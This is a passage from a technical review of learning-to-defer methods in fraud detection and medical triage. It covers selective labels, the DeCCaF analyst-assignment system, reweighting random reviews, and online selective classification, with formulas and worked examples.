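Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried the standard correction for selective labels, which gives more weight to reviewed payments that had been unlikely to get a review. The correction made the classifier trained on reviewed alerts worse, and alert precision fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–15 data and to 59% on the 2013 data.

They attribute the drop to the correction giving the least weight to the payments that look most like fraud, because those are the most likely to be reviewed. These are also the payments the classifier has to rank well. The correction did help in a check where they chose the training payments at random among purchases above €500, so that selection depended only on the amount. However, the weighted classifier used a different kind of random forest from the unweighted one, which could account for some of the drop.

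Another possible remedy is to review randomly chosen payments, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues dismissed this as unrealistic. They expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, and each such check would take the place of a check on a riskier payment.

Some of the same researchers later tested it anyway in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018), replaying 12 million payments over 60 days with 100 reviews a day. Giving five of the daily reviews to random payments lowered precision, which isn't surprising, because 300 random reviews over two months should find less than one fraud at a fraud rate of 0.2%. Adding 1,000 random payments a day to the training data, labeled genuine without checking, improved precision by 5.84%. About two of each day's 1,000 would really be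 frauds, but the rest gave the classifier examples of normal payments.

Random review matters more where there are no late labels. An insurer, for example, learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted risk. They found that its model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however many claims it investigated. Choosing claims at random, with riskier ones more likely to be chosen, appeared to fix this. A card company's mistakes are less permanent than an insurer's because its customers eventually report the kinds of fraud it overlooks.

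### Fraud streams in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 and 2017 results are dated because of their random forests and short waits, and there is less recent work to replace them than one might expect. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), a review of methods for updating models without retraining them from scratch, found few studies that treat fraud as the main problem.

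*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used nine weeks of payments at Coinbase, where labels took two weekly cycles to become usable. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 of the 813 frauds in the data. A conventional model with periodic retraining caught only nine percentage points more of the attack than a model that was never updated. Labels from the eighth week would have become usable in the tenth, after the test had ended.

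A language model did much better. Without any labelled examples of the attack, it caught 38 points more than the never-updated model. It compared each payment with the customer's recent history, so it could detect a sudden change in behaviour. The full system also used late labels to write simple rules that overrode the language model's borderline decisions, which raised its lead over the never-updated model to 42 points.

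Training on unlabelled payments can also reduce the number of labels a model needs. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million payment histories without fraud labels and then adapted it to each business. With 76 labelled frauds from a digital wallet, it caught 28% of the wallet's fraud by flagging 0.5% of payments. The same network without the first stage caught 10%, even with all 732 labelled frauds. Han and colleagues didn't test how well the model keeps up as fraud changes, but a model that needs fewer labels should be easier to retrain on recent ones.

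Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, leaves the fraud model alone and asks when a company may let it approve payments without review. Deng proves that past records can't answer this unless the company assumes some limit on how fast fraud can change. The proposed test uses randomly audited payments and lets the model approve a group of payments only if

$$\text{upper estimate of past fraud rate}+\text{assumed daily rise}\times\text{average age of the audits}\;\leq\;\text{risk limit}.$$

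In one example from online shopping, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15.2 days had found 85 frauds. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the group passed if fraud was assumed to be stable. An assumed rise of 0.01 percentage points a day would have added 0.15 points and put the estimate above the limit. Audits also take analysts' time. With labels three days late, auditing 10% of payments on this dataset led to human review of 23% of all payments. Auditing only 5% raised the share reviewed to 27%, because there was too little evidence to let the model approve as many payments.

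### What the investigators' labels leave out

Deng's test is closer to a deferral decision than anything in the 2015 and 2017 studies, but it measures only the model's mistakes, not whether analysts would do better on the same payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues don't estimate this either. Their method updates the fraud model but not the rule for involving people, which gives investigators the highest-scoring cases, up to the number they can handle.

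The company's records couldn't support a better rule anyway. Investigators label a payment after speaking to the cardholder, and the system treats that label as the truth, so the human prediction and the true label are always identical. The company could ask investigators to record their own prediction before calling the cardholder, which would give it a separate human prediction and true label for each payment, though still only for payments the model had flagged.

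## Bank-account applications, with at most one human prediction per case

A bank that recorded its analysts' own predictions and later learned the true labels would have most of the data needed for learning to defer, but usually only one analyst reviews each case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) designed a system for such records, the "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework" (DeCCaF), and tested it on bank-account applications.

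An alert model screens every application and flags the suspicious ones. DeCCaF then assigns each flagged application to a classifier or one of nine analysts to accept or reject.

### Three parts, trained separately

The classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. It learns from the true label of every alert, including those that analysts decided, but not from applications that raised no alert. Alves and colleagues chose this approach over joint training so that the classifier can be used when analysts are away.

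A separate model of human error takes the features of an application and a number identifying an analyst, and estimates the chance that the analyst would judge the application correctly. One prediction per alert is enough to train it, because each record becomes one example, such as "analyst 4 got this one right". All nine analysts share the model, so records about one analyst can improve the estimates for the others.

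The last part assigns the alerts in batches, for example once a day. Write $\hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a_i)$ for the estimated chance that alert $i$ gets the right decision if it goes to $a_i$, which can be the classifier or any analyst. The system looks for the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_i \hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a_i)$$

while giving each analyst only as many alerts as they can handle. Suppose Ana and Ben can take one alert each. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on alert 1 and 90% on alert 2, while Ben has 90% and 60%. Giving alert 1 to the better analyst leaves alert 2 with Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80. With thousands of alerts, finding the best assignment can take very long, so Alves and colleagues use a general-purpose solver and stop it after a time limit. More than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

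In the main setting, accepting one fraudulent application is treated as being as bad as rejecting about 17.5 honest ones. Alves and colleagues therefore give fraudulent applications 17.5 times as much weight when training both the classifier and the model of human error.

### A simulated bank

The data are one million synthetic applications, generated from anonymised real ones and covering eight months. Of these, 1.1% are fraudulent, and the mix of applications changes over time. Alves and colleagues trained the alert model on the first three months and set its threshold on the fourth, so that it flagged 5% of legitimate applications in one version and 15% in another. At the 5% setting it flagged 52% of the frauds in the later months, so the other 48% never reached DeCCaF or an analyst.

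The analysts were simulated too. For each alert, a program flipped the true label with a probability that depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. The analysts tended to err on different kinds of applications, and their average misclassification costs were spread around the classifier's. In the main setting with 5% of honest applications flagged, the analysts as a group were right on 73% of alerts. They wrongly rejected many honest applicants but missed few frauds.

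In the training months, each alert went to one randomly chosen analyst, which produced about 2,900 predictions per analyst. In the test, each analyst and the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts.

Alves and colleagues compared DeCCaF with four alternatives. Three were simple: reject every alert, let the classifier decide every alert, or assign alerts at random. The fourth was an existing learning-to-defer method with a separate error model for each analyst. It sends each alert to whoever has the highest score, or to the next person if that one has reached capacity. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1.

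| Honest applications flagged | Wrong rejections as costly as one missed fraud | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random | Separate error models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
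| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF was significantly better than separate error models in five of the six settings. The exception is the top row, where it was also no better than random assignment. Missed frauds were weighted so heavily there that the model of human error ranked the analysts' chances of being right worse than chance. Alves and colleagues give the average saving as 8.4%, roughly the difference between the last two columns.

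In the main setting with 5% flagged, about half of the drop from 4.58 to 3.4 came from using analysts at all, since random assignment already reached 4.0. Alves and colleagues credit the rest of DeCCaF's advantage to modelling the analysts jointly. But DeCCaF also plans the whole batch at once, while the rival method fills places one by one, so some of the gain may come from better planning. Each setting also used only one team of simulated analysts, which stayed the same across the 25 repetitions while the training assignments and workloads varied.

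### The first retraining

Alves and colleagues trained DeCCaF once, on alerts assigned at random, and never retrained it on records from its own assignments. Those records would differ because DeCCaF sends analysts the alerts it predicts they will judge well, so an analyst who seems poor at one kind of application stops receiving it and can't show any improvement. Workload limits reduce this problem a little, because on busy days some alerts go to someone other than the first choice. They help less in a bank that lets the classifier decide most alerts, where some kinds of application may reach no analyst.

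A real bank would also have a problem with selective labels, because it would never learn the true labels of the alerts its analysts rejected. In the main setting, the simulated analysts rejected 34% of alerts, and 97% of those they accepted were honest. A bank that could check only the accepted alerts would therefore conclude that its analysts were right 97% of the time, when they were actually right 73% of the time.

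Even when every true label is known, estimating what analysts would have predicted for kept cases depends on two conditions. The first, ignorability, is that whether a prediction is missing may depend on a case's recorded features but not on what the analyst would have answered. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a prediction. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) relies on both conditions to train a deferral system on records of past human decisions.

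A deferral rule that uses only recorded features automatically satisfies ignorability. Ignorability can fail if analysts pick their own cases, or if a supervisor reassigns cases for reasons that aren't in the record. A fixed rule violates overlap because it never defers some kinds of case.

### Filling in the missing predictions

Most research on learning to defer has not addressed missing expert predictions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), a theoretical paper on choosing between several experts, leaves them to future work. The methods that do address them mostly assume that the cases with expert predictions are a random sample.

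Mozannar and Sontag trained a small model to predict crowd workers' errors and used its estimates in place of missing predictions. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, needed far fewer human predictions. They first trained an image model on all the true labels, so that it learned to summarise each image for the task. They then trained a much smaller model to predict from these summaries whether the expert would be right, using both the few images with human predictions and the images without them. When the smaller model was confident about an image without a human prediction, they treated its answer as correct and trained it to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy.

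The method then generates an artificial expert prediction for every remaining image, using the true label if the small model predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong label otherwise. Any learning-to-defer method can train on the completed data. In tests with simulated experts on photographs in 20 classes, six expert predictions per class (120 in total for 40,000 training images) gave about 99% of the accuracy reached with expert predictions for every image.

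Twelve predictions from a real radiologist gave a similar result on chest X-rays. However, the method predicted this radiologist's mistakes no better with 500 predictions than with 12. It may have learned little beyond the fact that the radiologist was usually right.

Records from a deferral system would include the expert's predictions only on hard cases. The small model would then have to infer how the expert performs on easy cases, and training it on its own confident predictions as if they were correct could reinforce any errors in them.

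*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) extends the idea to a group of experts. A model uses a few of an expert's past answers and the true labels to build a profile of that expert, then predicts which other cases the expert would get right. The experiments used ten simulated experts, each always right on about 80% of the classes and always wrong on the rest. The model generated the remaining predictions from as few as two examples per class from each expert. As the number of examples grew, a deferral system trained on the generated predictions quickly approached the accuracy of one trained on the real predictions.

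The examples covered every class. If an expert's record had no road signs of a certain type, the profile would contain no direct evidence of how that expert classifies them. A model that learns from many experts could perhaps fill this gap from colleagues' records, but if the deferral rule leaves all signs of that type to the AI, no colleague's record will include them either.

Nguyen and colleagues' expectation-maximisation method, which *No Need for Learning to Defer?* calls Probabilistic L2D, also takes workload limits into account. The simplest version of such a method shows what happens without overlap. Suppose analysts have seen $n$ payments of one kind and judged $k$ of them correctly, while $u$ payments of the same kind have no human prediction. The method starts with a guess $p$ for the analysts' accuracy, fills in the missing payments using that guess, and recalculates:

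$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{k+u\,p}{n+u}.$$

If analysts judged four of five payments correctly and another 95 have no prediction, a starting guess of 50% becomes 51.5% after one update and slowly climbs to 80%, the accuracy on the five they judged. If analysts judged none, then $k$ and $n$ are zero and $p_{\text{new}}=p$, so a starting guess of 70% never changes. In a realistic model, different kinds of payment share parameters, so the guess would change, but only because of analysts' predictions on other kinds of payment.

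### Choosing whom to ask

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing which expert predictions to collect during training. True labels are already available, and any expert can answer any case for a price. For each case, the method picks one expert at random. It then takes all the deferral rules that still fit the evidence well and checks how much they disagree about sending the case to that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely the method is to collect the expert's prediction. Afterwards it drops the rules that now fit the evidence too much worse than the best one.

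The method needs no assumption about why predictions are missing, because it selects which ones to leave out, with known probabilities. On ten standard datasets, with simulated experts who each knew one class perfectly, it was about as accurate as training with every expert's prediction. It used 35–40% as many predictions on datasets with two classes, and less than 30% as many on those with more.

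Much of these savings comes from the limit of one question per case. With two experts, the limit alone cuts the number of predictions to 50%, so choosing carefully saved another 10 to 15 percentage points. In one dataset with 26 experts, one for each letter of the alphabet, the limit alone cuts the number to below 4%.

A bank could run this method before launch by paying analysts to answer the questions. The bank's ordinary deferral records couldn't replace those answers, because some questions could never come up. The method may also fail under drift, because its theory assumes that all cases come from the same unchanging source, and it never brings back a rule it has dropped. If fraud changes so that a dropped rule becomes the best one, the remaining rules may all agree on the wrong answer, in which case the method won't query an analyst.

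### Weighting cases from random review

Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally assigning random cases to each analyst. Their first reason is fairness. If the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's measured performance drops, and a manager might draw the wrong conclusion. The random cases would also provide data for retraining, since analysts' behaviour may change. Alves and colleagues didn't test this, but random assignment would restore overlap if it included cases that the classifier normally keeps.

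The resulting records are still lopsided, because they contain every deferred case but only a few of the kept ones. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each reviewed case a weight of one over its chance of review. Let $R$ equal 1 if an expert reviews a case and 0 otherwise, and let $e(x)$ be the chance of review. Deferred cases have $e(x)=1$. If the system reviews 1% of kept cases at random, they have $e(x)=0.01$. In Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, only the term with the human prediction needs to change:

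$$-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\frac{R}{e(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log s_\perp(x).$$

For a kept case, the second term is now absent 99 times out of 100 and a hundred times its normal size once. On average it is therefore the same as if an expert had reviewed every case:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{e(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\;\Big|\;x\right]=\frac{e(x)}{e(x)}\,P(m=y\mid x)=P(m=y\mid x).$$

The first equality holds because the random draw does not depend on the expert's answer or the true label. DeSalvo and colleagues weight experts' answers the same way, dividing by the chance of picking the expert times the chance of then asking that expert.

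If $e(x)=0$ for some kind of case, there are no reviews to weight, and collecting more records under the same rule doesn't help. Gao and colleagues show this in a simulation in which humans always took the same action on a fifth of the cases, so the data never included the result of the alternative. They compared their ordinary system with one that assumed the untried action was worse, which was true in the simulation. On a scale from −5,000 to 5,000, the ordinary system scored 1,981 points lower than the other with 300 training cases and still 1,740 lower with 2,000.

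That assumption makes sense when experienced people all agree on what to do. For a deferral system, it would mean assuming the rule was right to keep every case it kept, which is what the developers want to check. Gao and colleagues studied records made entirely by humans, and note that records from a deferral system will need more careful reweighting.

### What 950 reviews can show

In the two-worlds example, the model keeps 95,000 payments a month, including 2,000 with the new pattern. Reviewing a random 1% of these adds 950 reviews a month, or 19% more work for analysts who already handle 5,000 payments. About 20 of the reviewed payments will have the new pattern, though the number will usually fall between 11 and 29.

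Analysts are 90% accurate in world A and 50% accurate in world B. Suppose the developers conclude that they are in world A if at least 15 of 20 answers are right, and in world B otherwise. They will be wrong about 1% of the time in world A and 2% of the time in world B. One month of random review is therefore usually enough to decide whether analysts should take over the new pattern.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. The model is right on 60% of these payments. If the analysts were right on 65%, measuring their accuracy to within five points would take about 350 reviews. At 20 reviews a month, that is almost a year and a half, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then.

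The calculation also assumes that the developers know which payments to look at. If they instead split all 950 reviews into groups of 20 and searched for groups that analysts judge well, they would have about 47 groups to search. Even if analysts were only guessing, they would get at least 15 answers right in about one of those groups by luck.

True labels can help developers find where the model is making mistakes. They could then review 10% of the new pattern and only 0.5% of the other kept payments. This would take 665 reviews instead of 950, and 200 of them would cover the new pattern instead of 20. The weights would be 10 for the new pattern and 200 for the rest.

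### How the weights add noise

Large weights make estimates unstable. Suppose that in world A the random draw picks 25 payments with the new pattern, and analysts judge 22 correctly. Each judgement counts a hundred times, so the weighted estimate is 2,200 correct judgements on 2,000 payments, an accuracy of 110%. The estimate's standard deviation is about 21 percentage points, mostly because the number of payments picked varies by chance.

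As one remedy, Gao and colleagues mention dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of cases. Here that gives 22 out of 25, or 88%, and reduces the standard deviation to about seven points. Developers can also cap the weights, but then the reviewed payments no longer fully represent the unreviewed ones, and some of the original bias returns.

The problem is similar when the developers train on all human predictions together. A standard rule of thumb converts weighted data into an equivalent number of equally weighted cases, by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. These are the results for the 5,000 deferred payments plus random reviews at different rates:

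| Share of kept payments reviewed | Extra reviews a month | Expected reviews of the new pattern | Weight of each | Equivalent number of equally weighted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 2 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 1% | 950 | 20 | 100 | 1,052 |
| 5% | 4,750 | 100 | 20 | 5,249 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 200 | 10 | 10,471 |

At a review rate of 1%, the company collects 5,950 human predictions, but it can estimate the analysts' accuracy over all payments only about as precisely as it could with predictions on 1,052 randomly chosen payments. The deferred payments add almost no precision because they make up only 5% of all payments.

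A deferral rule, however, compares the analysts with the model separately for each kind of payment. Within a group of payments that all had the same chance of review, the weights are equal and don't affect the estimated accuracy. A flexible model with enough data would therefore still need random reviews, but could learn from them without weights. A simple model that can't fit every kind of payment well also needs random reviews, and the weights matter more for it because they make each kind count in proportion to how common it really is.

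### Sending unfamiliar inputs to humans

Another approach is to defer cases that look unlike the training data. The classifier and the model of human error have no basis for their estimates on such cases, and people may handle them better.

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) tested this on the same bank-account data. The system measures how common similar applications were in training, separately among honest and fraudulent ones. If an application is too unusual for both groups, it goes to the analyst with the best average record, as far as workloads allow. All other alerts go through ordinary learning to defer. A gentler version always uses learning to defer, but the more unusual the application, the more it moves the classifier's prediction towards even odds and each analyst's estimated accuracy towards that analyst's average.

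To imitate input drift, Pearson added random noise to the features of 20% of the alerts in the last month. With five simulated analysts who could take 40% of alerts, these were the costs per 100 alerts:

| Noise | Ordinary learning to defer | Gentler version | Unusual alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.07 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| All features, low | 5.55 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
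| All features, high | 5.89 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

Sending unusual alerts straight to analysts helped most when the noise was strong, and made almost no difference when the noise affected only numerical features. The test probably overstates the analysts' accuracy on noisy applications. A real analyst would have to read the scrambled details, but the program simulates an analyst's answer by taking the true label and sometimes flipping it, so the simulated analyst can still be right.

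Gao and colleagues also found large gains, but in their hardest tests the system achieved them by sending every case to humans. In one, they trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. With a small penalty for each human decision, the algorithm alone scored 6,083, their ordinary deferral system 19,912, and the version that detects unfamiliar inputs 43,066. This last score equals that of humans working alone, because the system sent them every image. The same happened in a test with real human answers about scientific texts. A payment company whose analysts can see only 5% of cases could not defer every case.

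It also needed a small set of data from after the change to decide how unfamiliar an input must be before a human handles it. Without this data, a system may defer many unfamiliar cases that the model would have judged correctly.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't reveal concept drift when the inputs look the same as before. It uses only the features, so its output doesn't change if the same applications arrive but more of them are fraudulent. It also can't detect that an analyst has become less accurate on familiar applications. Fraudsters who copy the details of typical honest customers are especially hard to detect this way, because closer copies look more familiar. A random review of 1% of kept applications would still include about one in every hundred of these copies, however ordinary they look.

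## Labels that come only on request from a stronger model or a senior doctor

Customers report most of the frauds that a card company's model misses, but some systems get no such feedback. A smart speaker, for example, can interpret a command with its own small model or send it to a larger model in the cloud. Sending the command takes time and battery power, but the larger model returns a reliable answer. If the speaker relies on its own model, nobody reports whether the answer was right. A hospital's records have the same gap if a senior doctor examines only some patients and the others go home with an unconfirmed diagnosis.

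In the systems below, the developers treat the cloud model or the senior doctor as always right. They need to learn where their own model is wrong, and each piece of evidence requires a request to the expert. Because they assume the expert is right, they don't try to estimate the expert's accuracy, which was the main difficulty for the bank.

### Discarding every rule that errs

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, studied the device and the cloud, and mention medical tests and human review of security alarms as other uses. (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which the true label arrives only when the system answers.)

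The device starts with a list of $N$ candidate rules. Each rule combines a model with a deferral rule, so for any case it outputs either an answer or "ask". One rule on the list always outputs "ask". The device then treats each case as follows:

1. It collects the outputs of all the rules it has not yet discarded.
2. If they all output "ask", it asks the cloud.
3. Otherwise, it still asks the cloud with a small probability $p$. If it doesn't ask, it gives one of the answers that the surviving rules output.
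4. After a random request, it discards every rule whose answer differed from the cloud's. Rules that output "ask" survive.

The device can never discard the rule that always asks, so any case it would otherwise answer alone goes to the cloud with probability $p$, no matter how long the remaining rules have agreed on the answer.

Gangrade and colleagues compare the device with the best rule in hindsight, meaning the rule that makes no mistakes on the whole stream of cases and asks least often. Let $M$ be the device's mistakes over $T$ cases, $A$ its requests and $A^*$ the requests of the best rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

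$$M\le\frac{9N\log(2N/\delta)}{p},\qquad A-A^*\le pT+\sqrt{2p(1-p)T\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta).$$

For a fixed $p$, the limit on mistakes stays the same however long the device runs, but the extra requests keep growing. If the developers know $T$ in advance and set $p=\sqrt{N/T}$, the limits on mistakes and extra requests both grow roughly with the square root of $T$.

The limit on mistakes is too loose to use as a forecast. With 600 rules, $p=1\%$ and 95% confidence, it is 5.4 million mistakes, even for a device that handles only a million cases. Gangrade and colleagues also give a variant for unchanging data that picks among the surviving rules at random, favouring those that have requested labels less often. Its limit on the average number of mistakes is about 223,000 for the same million cases.

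### Why fewer requests mean more mistakes

No method can avoid the trade-off between mistakes and extra requests. Suppose a device gets the same kind of case a million times. If the obvious answer is always right, the device does best by never asking for a label. But if the obvious answer is wrong at random once in 1,000 cases, the device can avoid every mistake only by asking every time.

Suppose a method makes 1,000 requests in the safe world. In the risky world, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 requests all confirm the obvious answer. The method then has the same records as in the safe world, so it behaves the same way and makes about 1,000 mistakes on the remaining cases. It therefore makes at least 370 mistakes on average in the risky world.

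By the same calculation, a method that makes only 100 requests makes at least 3,700 mistakes against an error rate of one in 100. Cutting the requests to a tenth multiplies this minimum by ten. Gangrade and colleagues prove in general that the number of mistakes times the number of extra requests must grow at least in proportion to the number of cases. Their algorithm achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and the number of rules.

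### How long a mistake goes unnoticed

The rate of random requests also determines how quickly the device detects a new problem. If a surviving rule starts to get one kind of case wrong, each error has a chance $p$ of coinciding with a random request, so the chance of catching at least one of $n$ errors is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Chance of a random request | Extra requests per million cases, at most about | Errors until one is caught, on average | Errors until one is caught with 95% probability |
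|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 30 |

At $p=1\%$, a pattern that causes 800 errors a month, like the new fraud pattern in the two-worlds example, would take about four days to find on average. A pattern that causes ten errors a month would take ten months on average, and reaching a 95% chance of finding it would take two and a half years. More traffic shortens these times only if it brings more of the errors.

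The device may also make these errors repeatedly. Suppose ten new kinds of case arrive one after another, and for each kind a different surviving rule outputs a wrong answer while the others output "ask". Because the device is set to answer rather than ask when the rules disagree, it makes about 100 errors on each kind before it discards the rule responsible, or about 1,000 in total. Gangrade and colleagues use a similar sequence to show that their algorithm's mistakes can actually grow in proportion to the number of rules.

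### When the right answers change

The guarantee for the basic algorithm holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent who watches the device's earlier decisions, so it allows both input drift and concept drift. But it compares the algorithm with a single rule that makes no errors before or after the change, and such a rule may have to request labels for many cases.

Suppose the right response to "play the news" is a radio station through March and a podcast from April. Rule A always chooses the radio, and rule B always chooses the podcast. In January, a random request leads the device to discard B. In April, another request leads it to discard A. Only rules that output "ask" for this command remain, so the device sends it to the cloud from then on. The best error-free rule in hindsight also asks every time, so the device performs well compared with that rule. A device that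 could switch from A to B would need hardly any requests.

Drift therefore makes this system send more requests to the expert without making it much less accurate. That may be acceptable when the expert is a cloud model, but a team of analysts who can see only 5% of cases may get more requests than it can handle.

One remedy is to restart the algorithm every month with all the rules back on the list. The guarantee would then apply to each month separately, with that month's best error-free rule as the benchmark. But the device would have to relearn which rules are bad, making new mistakes each month.

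The guarantee also depends on the list of rules being finite. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, allow infinitely many rules and show that an opponent who chooses the cases can then defeat any method. For example, suppose cases lie on a line, with one correct answer to the left of an unknown boundary and another to the right. The opponent always picks a case in the middle of the stretch where the boundary could still be. Each request halves that stretch, but the next case falls in the middle of what is left, so the system must either keep asking or keep guessing. About ten requests would find the boundary among 600 possibilities, but with infinitely many the halving never ends. Réveillard and colleagues therefore assume that cases arrive at random from an unchanging source.

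### Rules that sometimes err

In practice, every useful rule makes some mistakes, and discarding it after the first one would soon leave nothing but "ask". Gangrade and colleagues met this problem when they tested the variant for unchanging data on CIFAR-10 photographs and readings from gas sensors. For the gas readings, the small model used 8 of 16 sensors, and a model with all 16 played the part of the cloud. None of their 600 rules was free of errors. They therefore discarded a rule only when its observed mistakes reached

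$$\varepsilon n+\sqrt{2\varepsilon n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels so far and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerated error rate. The device made about as many requests as the most accurate single rule, or fewer, and its extra mistakes per case stayed below a limit that shrinks as the stream gets longer.

These tests used unchanging data, and the relaxed criterion could react slowly to drift. If $\varepsilon=1\%$ and the right answers change after a rule has made no observed mistakes in its first 10,000 labels, the device needs about 115 observed mistakes to discard the rule. At $p=1\%$, that means more than 11,000 actual mistakes. Counting only the latest 1,000 labels would reduce this to about 1,500 actual mistakes, but the device would then discard some good rules when mistakes clustered by chance.

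The cloud model can change too. For the gas readings, the larger model's answer counted as the truth. If a provider replaces its cloud model with a worse one, the device counts every new disagreement as its own error and starts discarding correct rules.

*Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) gets stronger guarantees for small devices by assuming that the small model is right more often when its confidence is higher. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, rather than with its 2/3 power as in earlier methods. From 10,000 to a million cases, the logarithm grows by half and the 2/3 power grows about 22-fold. The assumption seems safe on familiar data, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong about something new.

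### An apprentice, a model and a senior doctor

*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) adds a second, less reliable person, an apprentice doctor who diagnoses each patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. The system can accept the diagnosis, intervene by recommending a different one, or request a full examination by a senior doctor. Only a request reveals the correct diagnosis. The system incurs a small penalty for intervening, because the apprentice has to reconsider, and a larger one for requesting an examination.

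The simplest policy picks the option with the lowest expected cost for the current patient. Write $\hat P(y)$ for the model's probability of diagnosis $y$, $\tilde y$ for the apprentice's diagnosis and $\hat y$ for the one the model considers most likely. If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: }1-\hat P(\tilde y),\qquad \text{intervene: }1-\hat P(\hat y)+k_{\text{int}},\qquad \text{request: }k_{\text{req}}.$$

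Suppose the apprentice's diagnosis is "normal", while the model assigns a probability of 30% to normal, 60% to mildly impaired and 10% to at risk of dementia. With $k_{\text{int}}=0.1$ and $k_{\text{req}}=0.6$, the expected loss is 0.7 for accepting, 0.5 for intervening and 0.6 for requesting, so the system intervenes.

This policy would be ideal if the model's probabilities were correct. But when the model is confident and wrong, the system requests no label and repeats the mistake with similar patients.

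Bandit methods, the usual remedy in machine learning, are poorly suited to this problem. They try uncertain actions to learn how well they work, which makes sense when every action reveals its own result. Here the system has five possible actions (accept, request, or recommend one of three diagnoses), and it learns only from requests. Trying an unusual diagnosis as an experiment risks harming the patient and teaches the system nothing. Optimistic methods, which favour uncertain actions because they might turn out well, are even less suitable. The penalty for a request is known exactly, so optimism raises the estimated value of only the other actions, and Jarrett and colleagues point out that the system then makes fewer requests.

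### What a label is worth

A simple fix is to follow the lowest-penalty policy but send a random 10% of patients to the senior doctor. Jarrett and colleagues object that the model learns much more from some labels than from others, which random selection ignores. Their policy, UMPIRE, lowers the penalty for a request when the answer would be informative.

It measures this by drawing many plausible versions of the model, all based on the labels so far, and comparing their predictions for the patient. Let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when all $m$ diagnoses are equally likely. The expected information from the label is

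$$I=H(\text{average prediction})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction}).$$

If all versions make the same prediction, $I$ is 0, even if that prediction is evenly split between classes. An even split means the case itself is hard, and its label would teach the model little. If the versions disagree, the label helps to show which of them are right.

Jarrett and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the label can be expected to reduce the model's error rate. The bound is proportional to a number $g(I)$ that solves $(1+g)\log(1+g)-g=I$. UMPIRE then uses the reduced cost

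$$k_{\text{req}}\left(1-\frac{g(I)}{g(\log m)}\right)$$

in place of $k_{\text{req}}$ and otherwise follows the lowest-cost policy.

In the example, suppose that all versions of the model give 30%, 60% and 10%. A request still costs 0.6, more than the 0.5 for intervening, so the system intervenes. For a second patient, half of the versions give 10%, 80% and 10%, and the other half give 50%, 40% and 10%. The average prediction is the same, but $I$ is now about 0.11, which lowers the cost of a request to 0.44, so the system asks the senior doctor.

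The reduction is based on an upper bound, so the real benefit of a label may be much smaller. It also doesn't account for how many patients are still to come, although a label should be worth more with 10,000 patients ahead than with ten. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, address the timing of requests more directly by looking for the schedule that minimises the number of mistakes plus a fixed penalty for each request, though for a simple linear classifier and unchanging data.

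### Results with a simulated apprentice

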